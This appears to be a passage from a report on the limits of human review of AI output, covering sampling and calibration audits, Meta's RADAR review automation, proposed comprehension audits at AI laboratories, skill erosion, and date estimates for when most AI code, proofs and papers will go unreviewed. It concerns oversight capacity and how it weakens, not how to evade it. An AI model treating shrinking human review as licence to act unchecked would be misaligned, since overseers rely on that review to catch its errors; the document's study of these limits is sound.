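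Sampling is a poor defence against a single disastrous fault. If one output in a million would erase a customer's records, a sample of 300 has a 0.03% chance of including it. Clustered faults are easy to miss too. Suppose an insurer's AI writes 100,000 letters and misreads one old policy, making all 200 letters about it wrong. A random sample of 300 letters has about a 55% chance of containing none of them. Sampling some letters from every policy would solve this, but only if the insurer knows that faults cluster by policy.

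Safety tests have the same difficulty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful answers. Someone who initially considered harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely would still put the chance of the higher rate at about 44% after the test. Reducing that to about 5% would require roughly 6,000 prompts, all without a harmful answer.

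### Limits on checking an AI's confidence

Reviewers could save time by skipping the outputs an AI is most confident about. That is safe only if the AI is well *calibrated*, so that, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) derives limits on how well anyone can check calibration.

If an AI makes one error in 10,000 answers, an auditor needs about 10,000 answers with known solutions to detect a calibration gap as large as the error rate. With many fewer, the sample will probably contain no errors. Measuring the gap precisely is harder. With randomly chosen answers, the smallest gap an auditor can measure is roughly the cube root of *L* × *p* / *m*, where *p* is the AI's error rate, *m* is the number of checked answers, and *L* limits how sharply the gap can change with confidence. Halving the smallest measurable gap therefore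 takes eight times as many answers. If the auditor can choose which confidence levels to test, the smallest measurable gap doesn't depend on *L*, and halving it takes only four times as many answers.

Wang also finds that the number of answers needed to audit a chain of AI steps can grow exponentially with the chain's length. At *L* = 2, a ten-step chain takes 1,024 times as many answers as a single step. This assumes that each step magnifies the previous step's calibration gap as much as *L* allows, so real chains may need far fewer.

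These results assume that calibration changes smoothly with confidence, and they describe the worst case. They also apply only to calibration error, which is harder to measure than the plain fault rate. On a test of 14,042 questions, Wang puts the smallest reliable difference at 0.6 percentage points for accuracy and 2.8 for calibration. The 3/*n* rule therefore still holds, but an organisation needs far more evidence before it uses an AI's confidence to decide what people read.

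### Sending the risky work to people

Meta uses a system called RADAR to sort code changes by risk on a large scale (Adams, Banga and colleagues, *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, 2026). The company introduced it after changes per developer rose 51% in a year and the share reviewed within 24 hours fell.

| Type of change | What it needs to merge without human review |
|---|---|
| Fixed transformation, such as renaming a function everywhere | People have approved the transformation once |
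| AI change made from a stored prompt | The prompt has caused no incidents in 60 days, the risk score is low enough, an AI reviewer approves, and the daily limit has room |
| Human-written change | The risk score is in the lowest 5% by default, an AI reviewer approves, and the author and files meet further conditions |

The system excludes open-source code and code covered by financial-reporting rules. Each organisation within Meta sets its own risk threshold, and one has effectively switched off the risk score for automated changes and relies on the AI reviewer. The organisations that set these thresholds also want their changes merged quickly.

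RADAR has merged more than 331,000 changes. The changes it reviewed were reverted at a third of the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR picks easy changes, such as removing unused code, so these rates would be low even if its checks caught nothing. Still, the figures show that Meta can find a large group of changes that seldom cause trouble soon after merging.

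Sorting will sometimes be wrong. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 of 100,000 changes would cause an incident. The 10,000 flagged changes include 60 of them, and if reviewers catch 60% of those, they prevent 36 incidents. Reviewing a random 10% of all changes would prevent 6. But the other 40 incidents come from changes that nobody read. Meta can pause the automation after an incident or permanently block the prompt responsible, but this helps only after somebody notices the damage.

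Reviewers also treat AI authorship as a sign of risk. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 85.4% of respondents were willing to accept a documentation update that had passed automated tests, without asking for more explanation, if a human wrote it, compared with 66.9% if an AI did. If reviewers act on this difference, even routine AI changes will take up time that a risk score was supposed to free.

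Sorting can also work within a single change. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a tool that ranks the parts of an AI-written change by severity so that reviewers can start with the worst. Its benchmark uses human reviewers' past comments as the right answers, so the tool gets no credit for finding a fault that people missed.

### Reviewing decisions instead of changes

People could instead review the decisions that the code has to respect. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (Gholinejad, 2026) proposes that people approve a project's design decisions and the contracts between its parts, while automated checks compare every change with them. For example, a team might record that a program can retry a payment only three times because the bank charges for each attempt. An agent could not learn that reason from the code, and without the record it might remove the limit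 as an improvement.

Gholinejad's argument rests on a model in which some of these records are out of date. Suppose each change relies on five records, each with a 5% chance of being out of date. About 23% of changes then rely on at least one outdated record. If reviewers can read 100 changes a week and catch 80% of the affected changes they read, about 5 affected changes go undetected each week when agents make 100 changes, and about 208 when they make 1,000. Reducing the share of outdated records to 1% would cut the 208 to about 45 without adding reviewers.

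The method therefore depends on current records, since a check against an outdated record will approve the wrong change. In a sample of 452 popular GitHub projects, 49% had a file of instructions for coding agents. In the median file that referred to other files or folders in the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those references were broken, depending on how they were counted. Broken references don't prove that the instructions are wrong, but they suggest that many teams don't maintain these files closely.

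Gholinejad has built a tool called OSTEON for this method but has not reported measuring its effect. The method also depends on decisions being much rarer than changes. That is plausible for maintenance, where one decision can govern thousands of edits. In new products, where most features involve new choices, people could have nearly as much to review as before.

### Comprehension audits

None of these methods tests whether the people who approve the work understand it. Bodkin and colleagues propose *comprehension audits* for AI laboratories, in which independent experts question the people responsible for a piece of research.

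Auditors would work inside the laboratory for months and follow its projects. They would audit contributions such as a new training method, or an experiment and its conclusions. A single contribution may include hundreds of agents' runs. They would pick some contributions at random and others because of warning signs, such as a lack of human comments. They would study the work before telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice.

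The meeting resembles a doctoral thesis defence and might last 90 minutes. The team explains how they designed the work, how the code behaves, and why they made their choices. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions. At least one team member must be able to answer questions on each important point. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers don't know.

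The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure, and one critical gap is enough to fail. They judge what the team understood when it approved the work, so learning it afterwards doesn't count. After a failure, the laboratory must pause development of the contribution and every release that depends on it until the auditors confirm that the team has fixed the problem. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything. A team can appeal to a review board, but the restrictions stay in force during the appeal.

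The audits are meant to detect a widespread loss of understanding, so a small sample can be enough. If a quarter of contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, that chance drops to 58%, and raising it to 99% takes 90 audits.

One objection is the time audits take. A pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours per audit. Bodkin and colleagues consider the audits well worth this time at the leading laboratories but accept that they may be hard to extend further because suitable auditors are scarce. A laboratory could hardly object to so little staff time.

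Staff could also cram for an audit, which would make it misleading even if they learned the material properly, because the audited work would no longer be typical of the rest. Bodkin and colleagues propose giving short notice, asking unscripted follow-up questions, checking records made when the work was done, and requiring that failing not harm anyone's career. These measures should stop staff from learning a large system from scratch in time for the audit, but a team that half understood its work might still pass.

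Competitive pressure is a harder problem, because a laboratory that is falling behind has a strong incentive to weaken any process that can halt its releases. Bodkin and colleagues rely on independent auditors and public reports to counter this, and say that the strongest protection would be a legal requirement on all competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit outside evaluators, but neither has agreed to have its staff's understanding tested. Nobody has tried the audits yet, and if a pilot found few failures, it would be unclear whether the staff understood their work or the questions were too easy.

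### Making producers pay for review

Projects can also limit what reaches reviewers. In *The Final Bottleneck* (2026), the programmer Armin Ronacher compares a growing review queue to an overflowing bathtub, a problem that a bigger tub won't fix. The OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 open pull requests, and in queues like that many become too outdated to merge. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't already trust, and sometimes stops accepting outside contributions for a while. These measures protect reviewers' time immediately, but they also turn away capable newcomers, some of whom would have become reviewers.

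A deposit would let newcomers in while discouraging careless submissions. Suppose a project pays $500 for a genuine security flaw and keeps a $50 deposit when a report is false. Someone whose reports are right 5% of the time loses $22.50 per report on average, while someone who is right half the time gains $225. Without the deposit, both would gain by sending as many as they could. However, some good researchers can't spare $50, and a project that keeps the deposits profits from rejecting reports. It could give the money to charity instead.

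Liability can make a company pay when its own faulty output harms others, a case where submission limits and deposits don't help. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models a firm that decides how much human checking skill to maintain alongside an automated checker. In the model, a firm that bears only 30% of the harm from its errors keeps less than a quarter as much skill as one that bears all of it, and its staff catch 23% of errors instead of 50% when the automated checker fails.

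Insurance could strengthen or weaken this incentive. If premiums depended on how many planted errors a firm's reviewers caught, the firm would save money by reviewing well. With a flat premium, the insurer would pay for the errors and the firm would have less reason to check.

### How AI use can erode skill

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a programming library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. All then took a quiz without AI. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks and scored about 4 points lower out of 27 on the quiz. The gap was largest in finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a reviewer most needs. The group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them more.

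How people used the assistant seemed to matter a lot. The four who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who generated code and then asked questions about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and because people chose their own approach, the more curious programmers may simply have learned more.

Other experiments had similar results. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), people who had used AI for 12 problems then solved fewer problems without it than a control group did, and gave up more often. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without help, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The second result is weaker evidence, because people who found the puzzles hard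 were probably more likely to ask for help.

All three studies cover short periods and mostly unfamiliar tasks, so they don't show that experienced reviewers lose skills they already have. The best-known evidence of such a loss comes from colonoscopy. After clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. This evidence is disputed because, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) explains, the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly. Skill loss among experts is therefore plausible but unproven, while the evidence that AI can stop novices from learning is much stronger.

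### Keeping reviewers in practice

Gan and Gan's model suggests that improving an automated checker can leave an organisation less prepared for the checker's failure. While a good checker works, human skill prevents few additional errors, so even a firm that bears all the harm spends less on maintaining it. These are the simulated detection rates for such a firm:

| Automated checker | While it works | When it first fails | Ten periods later |
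|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The figures depend on assumed costs and rates of forgetting, and the best checker still gives the lowest total cost. But a firm that promises human review as a backup should test its staff without the checker, because their results with it are a poor guide to how well they would review without it. Planning to retrain them after a failure isn't enough. If people lose 10% of their skill each period and retraining takes four periods to work, they need to start with 37% more skill than the job requires.

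Nuclear power and aviation already have rules that require practice. To stay active, an American reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter. Operators who fall short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators also take a yearly test. Airline pilots need three take-offs and landings every 90 days. Gan and Gan suggest similar rules for reviewers: a minimum amount of checking without AI, regular tests on known errors, and supervised work for anyone who falls behind. The evidence that such rules preserve skill is mostly observational. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted manual flying skill better than total experience did.

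Someone also has to record how often people practice. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged more manual flying, but three years later government auditors found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually.

Practice takes time from reviewers who are already short of it, although the effect is modest. If reviewers in the earlier worked example spent a tenth of their hours on exercises, each crossover date would come about five weeks sooner. They would lose less time if they practised on real outputs, reviewing some without AI before seeing the automated checker's findings.

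## Estimated dates by domain

The table gives this report's own estimates of when each domain crosses the two thresholds. These combine published measurements with assumptions about growth. For several kinds of output, the measurements are too limited to support a date.

| Output | First limit | Fewer than half reviewed | Fewer than a tenth reviewed | Confidence | What would move the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
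| Code at companies that use AI heavily | Cost | Already passed | Late 2026 to early 2030, most likely 2027 | High for a half, low for a tenth | Changes doubling more slowly than every 18 months |
| Code at AI laboratories | Volume | Probably 2025 | Late 2025 to mid-2027 | Low | A laboratory publishing the share of changes that people examine |
| AI proofs released in bulk | Volume | Probably October 2026 | No date | Medium | A count of the proofs that specialists have read |
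| Mathematics preprints in fast-growing fields | Volume | Late 2027 | Early 2030 | Low | Growth in the number of willing referees |
| Protein designs on a computer | Cost | Already passed | Already passed | Medium | Much cheaper binding tests |
| New drugs | Volume | No date | No date | High while trials remain compulsory | Regulators accepting computer tests in place of trials |
| Conference papers | Volume | Late 2027 at the earliest | Late 2028 at the earliest | Low | The share of reviews that AI writes in full |
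| Medical notes | Volume | No date | No date | Low | Doctors signing most notes unchanged |
| Hard diagnoses | Competence | No date | No date | Low | A test of how many AI errors doctors catch |
| Document searches in lawsuits | Cost | Passed in some cases by about 2012 | Close to the threshold | Medium | Courts demanding larger samples |
| Court filings | Cost | No date | No date | Low | An audit of randomly chosen filings |

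### Company code in full

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The paper doesn't give a month for the first figure, but it measures volume growth from a baseline of January to April 2025, and the data end in April 2026. If the 39% dates from the middle of that baseline, the fall took about 13.5 months.

If the share fell by a constant proportion each month, then

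halving time = 13.5 × ln 2 / ln(39/21) ≈ 15 months.

The time it needs to fall from 21% to 10% is

13.5 × ln(21/10) / ln(39/21) ≈ 16 months,

which gives August 2027. Rounding in the two shares could move this by a month or two either way. The first threshold needs no extrapolation, since the company was already below a half before it told its engineers to double their output.

The date depends much more on the assumptions than on the rounding. In the last five rows below, any rate that the row doesn't vary keeps its original value. At the original rates, the number of changes doubles about every 8 months, the number of reviewers doubles about every 23 months, and each reviewer writes slightly more commented reviews over time.

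| Assumption | Share reaches 10% |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | August 2027 |
| The 39% dates from June 2025 | April 2027 |
| The 39% dates from January 2024 | December 2028 |
| The share falls in a straight line | December 2026 |
| Changes double every 6 months | February 2027 |
| Changes double every 12 months | May 2029 |
| Changes double every 24 months | Never |
| The number of reviewers stops growing | February 2027 |
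| Growth in changes doubles | October 2026 |

The supply of commented reviews was doubling about every 18 months, so the human-checked share stops falling if code changes double more slowly than that. The company could keep this share above a tenth while still producing more code each year, if growth slowed by somewhat more than half.

Cost is one reason to expect a slowdown. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold. If spending and pull requests kept growing at the same relative rates, another 1.7-fold increase in pull requests would bring the cost to about $17,000 per developer per month. The median OpenAI researcher already uses more than $12,000 of AI a month at list prices, but an ordinary software company may be less willing to pay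 that much. Cheaper models would weaken this argument.

The age of the code matters too. He and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% is too small to distinguish from chance. A bank whose main systems are decades old would probably see slower growth in changes than this company did, so human review there would probably stay feasible for longer. He and colleagues treat the company's gains as an upper bound rather than an average because conditions there were so favourable.

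The date could also come sooner. The number of reviewers grew by half in about a year, but it can't exceed the number of people able to review. If the company extended automatic approval from some changes to most, the share could fall below a tenth within weeks.

A looser measure gives much later dates. The share of changes with any human review, including silent approvals, fell from 89% to 68%. At that pace it would reach 50% in July 2027 and 10% in 2034. A manager who counts approvals could therefore still report, years after written comments had become rare, that people review a good part of the code.

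### If companies follow open-source projects

In public projects, by contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of agent-written changes reviewed by humans rose to about 86%, the same as for human-written changes. If companies followed the same path, their review coverage would rise and then level off, with no crossover on that measure.

That is a weak reason to doubt the August 2027 date. Coverage includes silent approvals, which also held up fairly well at the company. In the AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, humans commented on specific lines in 20% to 26% of changes, close to the company's 21%. If that share stays level, these projects will never cross the second threshold. But their maintainers can reject changes they have no time to read, and an employer with a target for merged changes has less reason to do so.

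Most of the scenarios above fall between late 2026 and early 2030, the range in the first table. The year 2027 seems most likely because recent growth would only have to continue, and because automatic approval was already spreading when the study ended.

### AI laboratories

No AI laboratory has published the share of its code that people check, so dates for the laboratories have to be estimated from the volume of code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If people spent the same time on review at the same pace, the share they examined would have fallen to an eighth of its 2024 level. If that share started between 40% (about the level at the software company) and 80% (the rate of formal review in AI projects), it would have been between 5% and 10% by mid-2026.

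Engineers who no longer write code have more time to review it. If they tripled their reviewing time, the share of code they reviewed would have been between 15% and 30%. Merged code per engineer doubled about every 7.5 months over this period, and at that rate 30% would fall to 10% by about May 2027. The estimated date for the second threshold therefore ranges from late 2025 to mid-2027. Even with three times as much reviewing, a laboratory that started at 80% would have fallen below half by about the end of 2025.

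These estimates are for a laboratory like Anthropic. Google DeepMind reports that people still steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, which suggests that human review may remain feasible for longer at some laboratories. This evidence is inconclusive because an engineer can steer a change without examining the finished code. Estimates based on lines of code may also be too early if AI code is wordier and so quicker to read per line.

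### Mathematics and biology

The estimates for mathematics separate proofs that a company releases in bulk from papers that pass through journals. Refereeing all 372 results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 would take about 570 expert days, so most of them had probably not received a substantive human review when they appeared. The October date is based on this, though specialists may have reviewed some of the results since. Because the number of results is fixed, the reviewed share can rise again, and 186 careful reviews would bring it back to half.

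Preprints keep arriving, so the crossover formula applies to them more directly. Submissions have doubled in under a year in some areas. Suppose referees in such an area can just keep up today, submissions double every 12 months, and referees' time stays the same. Referees could then review half of new papers in December 2027 and a tenth in about April 2030. Journals that insist on refereeing everything they publish would have growing queues instead. Lean could make this crossover much less serious for correctness, as long as somebody checks the statements.

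In biology, the date depends on whether the output is a design on a computer or a treatment for patients. If the agent in the GM2A campaign used its full budget of 1,000 designs, experiments checked only 9% of them, which is already below both thresholds. This does little harm because nobody uses the 910 unchecked designs, and those that people do use get at least a binding test.

No date can be estimated for new drugs, because trials are compulsory and untested drugs wait for them instead of reaching patients. Hypotheses can be published without being tested. Estimating when human review of them will stop being feasible would require data on how many are ever tested and how that number is changing.

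### Peer review, medicine and law

Conferences will probably keep some human involvement in reviewing nearly every paper for at least another year. One detector estimated that AI had written 21% of ICLR's 2026 reviews in full. If each paper gets four reviews and the AI-written ones are spread at random, AI would have to write about 84% of all reviews before half of the papers had no human-written one. AI's share would reach that level in the late 2027 reviewing round if it doubled each year. Nine papers in ten would lack a human-written review if the share reached about 97%, which could happen a year later.

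The assumption that the share doubles each year is deliberately fast, and ICLR's new rules on AI use may prevent such growth. Human-written reviews can also be superficial, and the planted-flaw experiment suggests that peer review may be a weak check for errors well before either date.

In the study of 960 notes, doctors left 14.9% of the AI drafts unchanged. If any edit counts as evidence of substantive review, they reviewed 85%, far above both thresholds. But one measurement can't show a trend, and doctors may have changed the wording without checking the facts.

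For hard diagnoses, the first limit on human review is the reviewer's competence, and counting signatures can't show when reviewers reach it. Microsoft's study showed that its system outperformed physicians, but not whether physicians could spot the system's mistakes. Generalists may have already reached this limit, while specialists with good tests may still be years away from it.

Lawyers crossed the first threshold in document searches before modern AI existed. In the earlier illustration, they read only about 10% of a million documents. For court filings, the evidence is mostly a growing list of invented citations. The list shows that more lawyers and litigants are failing to check, but the share of AI-assisted filings that go unchecked could still be falling, because the total number is unknown.

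### Forecasts of AI progress

Output will probably grow faster if AI can do longer tasks. METR tracks the length of task that AI can complete without help, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, this length has been doubling about every four months, but it used to double every seven months. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024. By June 2026, METR had found that it was at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure.

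If task length kept doubling every four months from June 2026, it would reach about 360 hours, or nine working weeks, by the end of 2027. If reviewing a task takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do it, a reviewer would spend 1.6 hours on a 16-hour task but 36 hours on a 360-hour one. Review work could then grow more than twentyfold even if the number of outputs stayed the same. The code extrapolation would miss this growth because it counts changes.

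The number of commits has grown even faster. The Next Web reports that GitHub had about a billion commits in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, about 14 times the earlier average. At that rate, commits double roughly every three months. But agents save their work in many small steps, and Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose far more than releases did, so using this doubling time in the crossover formula would make the dates much too early.

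Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on one index of capabilities have recently risen 1.9 times as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate covers well-specified tasks. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI itself is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

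In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. He adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Machines can often check such tasks, so the acceleration may be weaker in the work that most needs human review.

Doubling the pace of model improvement doesn't necessarily double the growth in code. At the software company, developers who used AI did not increase their output significantly more than non-users did after any of three major model releases. The researchers call these estimates imprecise, partly because few developers still worked without AI by then, and a new model could have helped everyone at once. If code growth did double, the second threshold in the scenario table would fall in October 2026, two months ago, but there are no later figures from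 the company to test this.

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, used METR's estimate to revise its forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

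The 2027 date comes from several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Adjusting the full model to fit METR's estimate gives February 2027. These methods share much of the same evidence, most of it about Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support for the date than it appears.

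None of these is a forecast of when human review will end, but the superhuman researcher milestone comes closest because it bears on the competence limit. Once AI does research better than any person, a human reviewer who disagrees with it will more often be the one who is wrong. People might still catch some mistakes, as a weaker chess player can sometimes spot a stronger one's blunder, and they could still run experiments to test the results. But a laboratory could keep its human-checked share at 100% and still get very little protection. For AI research, 2027 or 2028 is therefore a plausible date for the competence limit, with low confidence.

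### When output waits for people

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the speed of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. If they are right, much AI output will go unused until institutions are ready for it. For years, people could then still check a large share of the output they use, even as AI produced far more than anyone could read.

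Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. This fits the absence of a date for new drugs, and the same probably holds for medical devices and court decisions. But they don't regard such bottlenecks as permanent, and they want researchers to ask whether testing could be faster, for instance by doing some of it on computers. If regulators allowed that, experts would have to judge whether a simulation was good enough to replace a trial, and biology could reach a competence limit that it doesn't face now.

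The argument is weaker for software. The company took ten months to reach its target, which supports the view that organisations change slowly. Yet when reviewers fell behind, the company let more code bypass them instead of making it wait. Organisations can remove a bottleneck by lowering their standards as well as by working faster, and lowering standards is easiest where no law requires a check and failures are slow to appear.

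Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. In their first tests, frontier agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Experts could therefore still recognise bad output in this kind of work in 2026, which suggests a later competence limit than the AI Futures Project forecasts. The result is less reassuring about volume, because someone has to read a bad paper before rejecting it.

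### The record of past forecasts

AI trends mostly continued over the past 18 months, although any extrapolation from them is open to the objection that they will soon level off. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still underestimated it, as did Todd. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

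Other scorecards are less one-sided. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the actual score was 40.7%, but forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of computer-security skills. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, which they later revised up to about 75%. Forecasts that extended existing trends have therefore been fairly accurate, though some that expected progress to accelerate sharply were premature.

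Errors of that size greatly affect the code date. If the number of changes grew at 75% of its earlier rate, the share would reach a tenth in October 2028 instead of August 2027. At 65%, it would reach a tenth in January 2030. The delay is long because the number of reviewers is also growing, and how fast the share falls depends on the difference between the two growth rates. This is why the range in the first table extends to early 2030.

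The forecasters' own revisions are another reason for caution. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made only slight changes in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but warned that METR's trend in task length was a weak guide because nobody knew what length, if any, would be enough to replace those engineers. Less than three months later, the forecast jumped to 2027. Even the fastest of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now infer from METR's report.

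These records also concern what AI can do, but the date for code depends at least as much on what managers decide. Comments on merged changes at the software company peaked at about 48% before the mandate, then fell to 21%. A trend line fitted to the data before the peak would have wrongly predicted a further rise.
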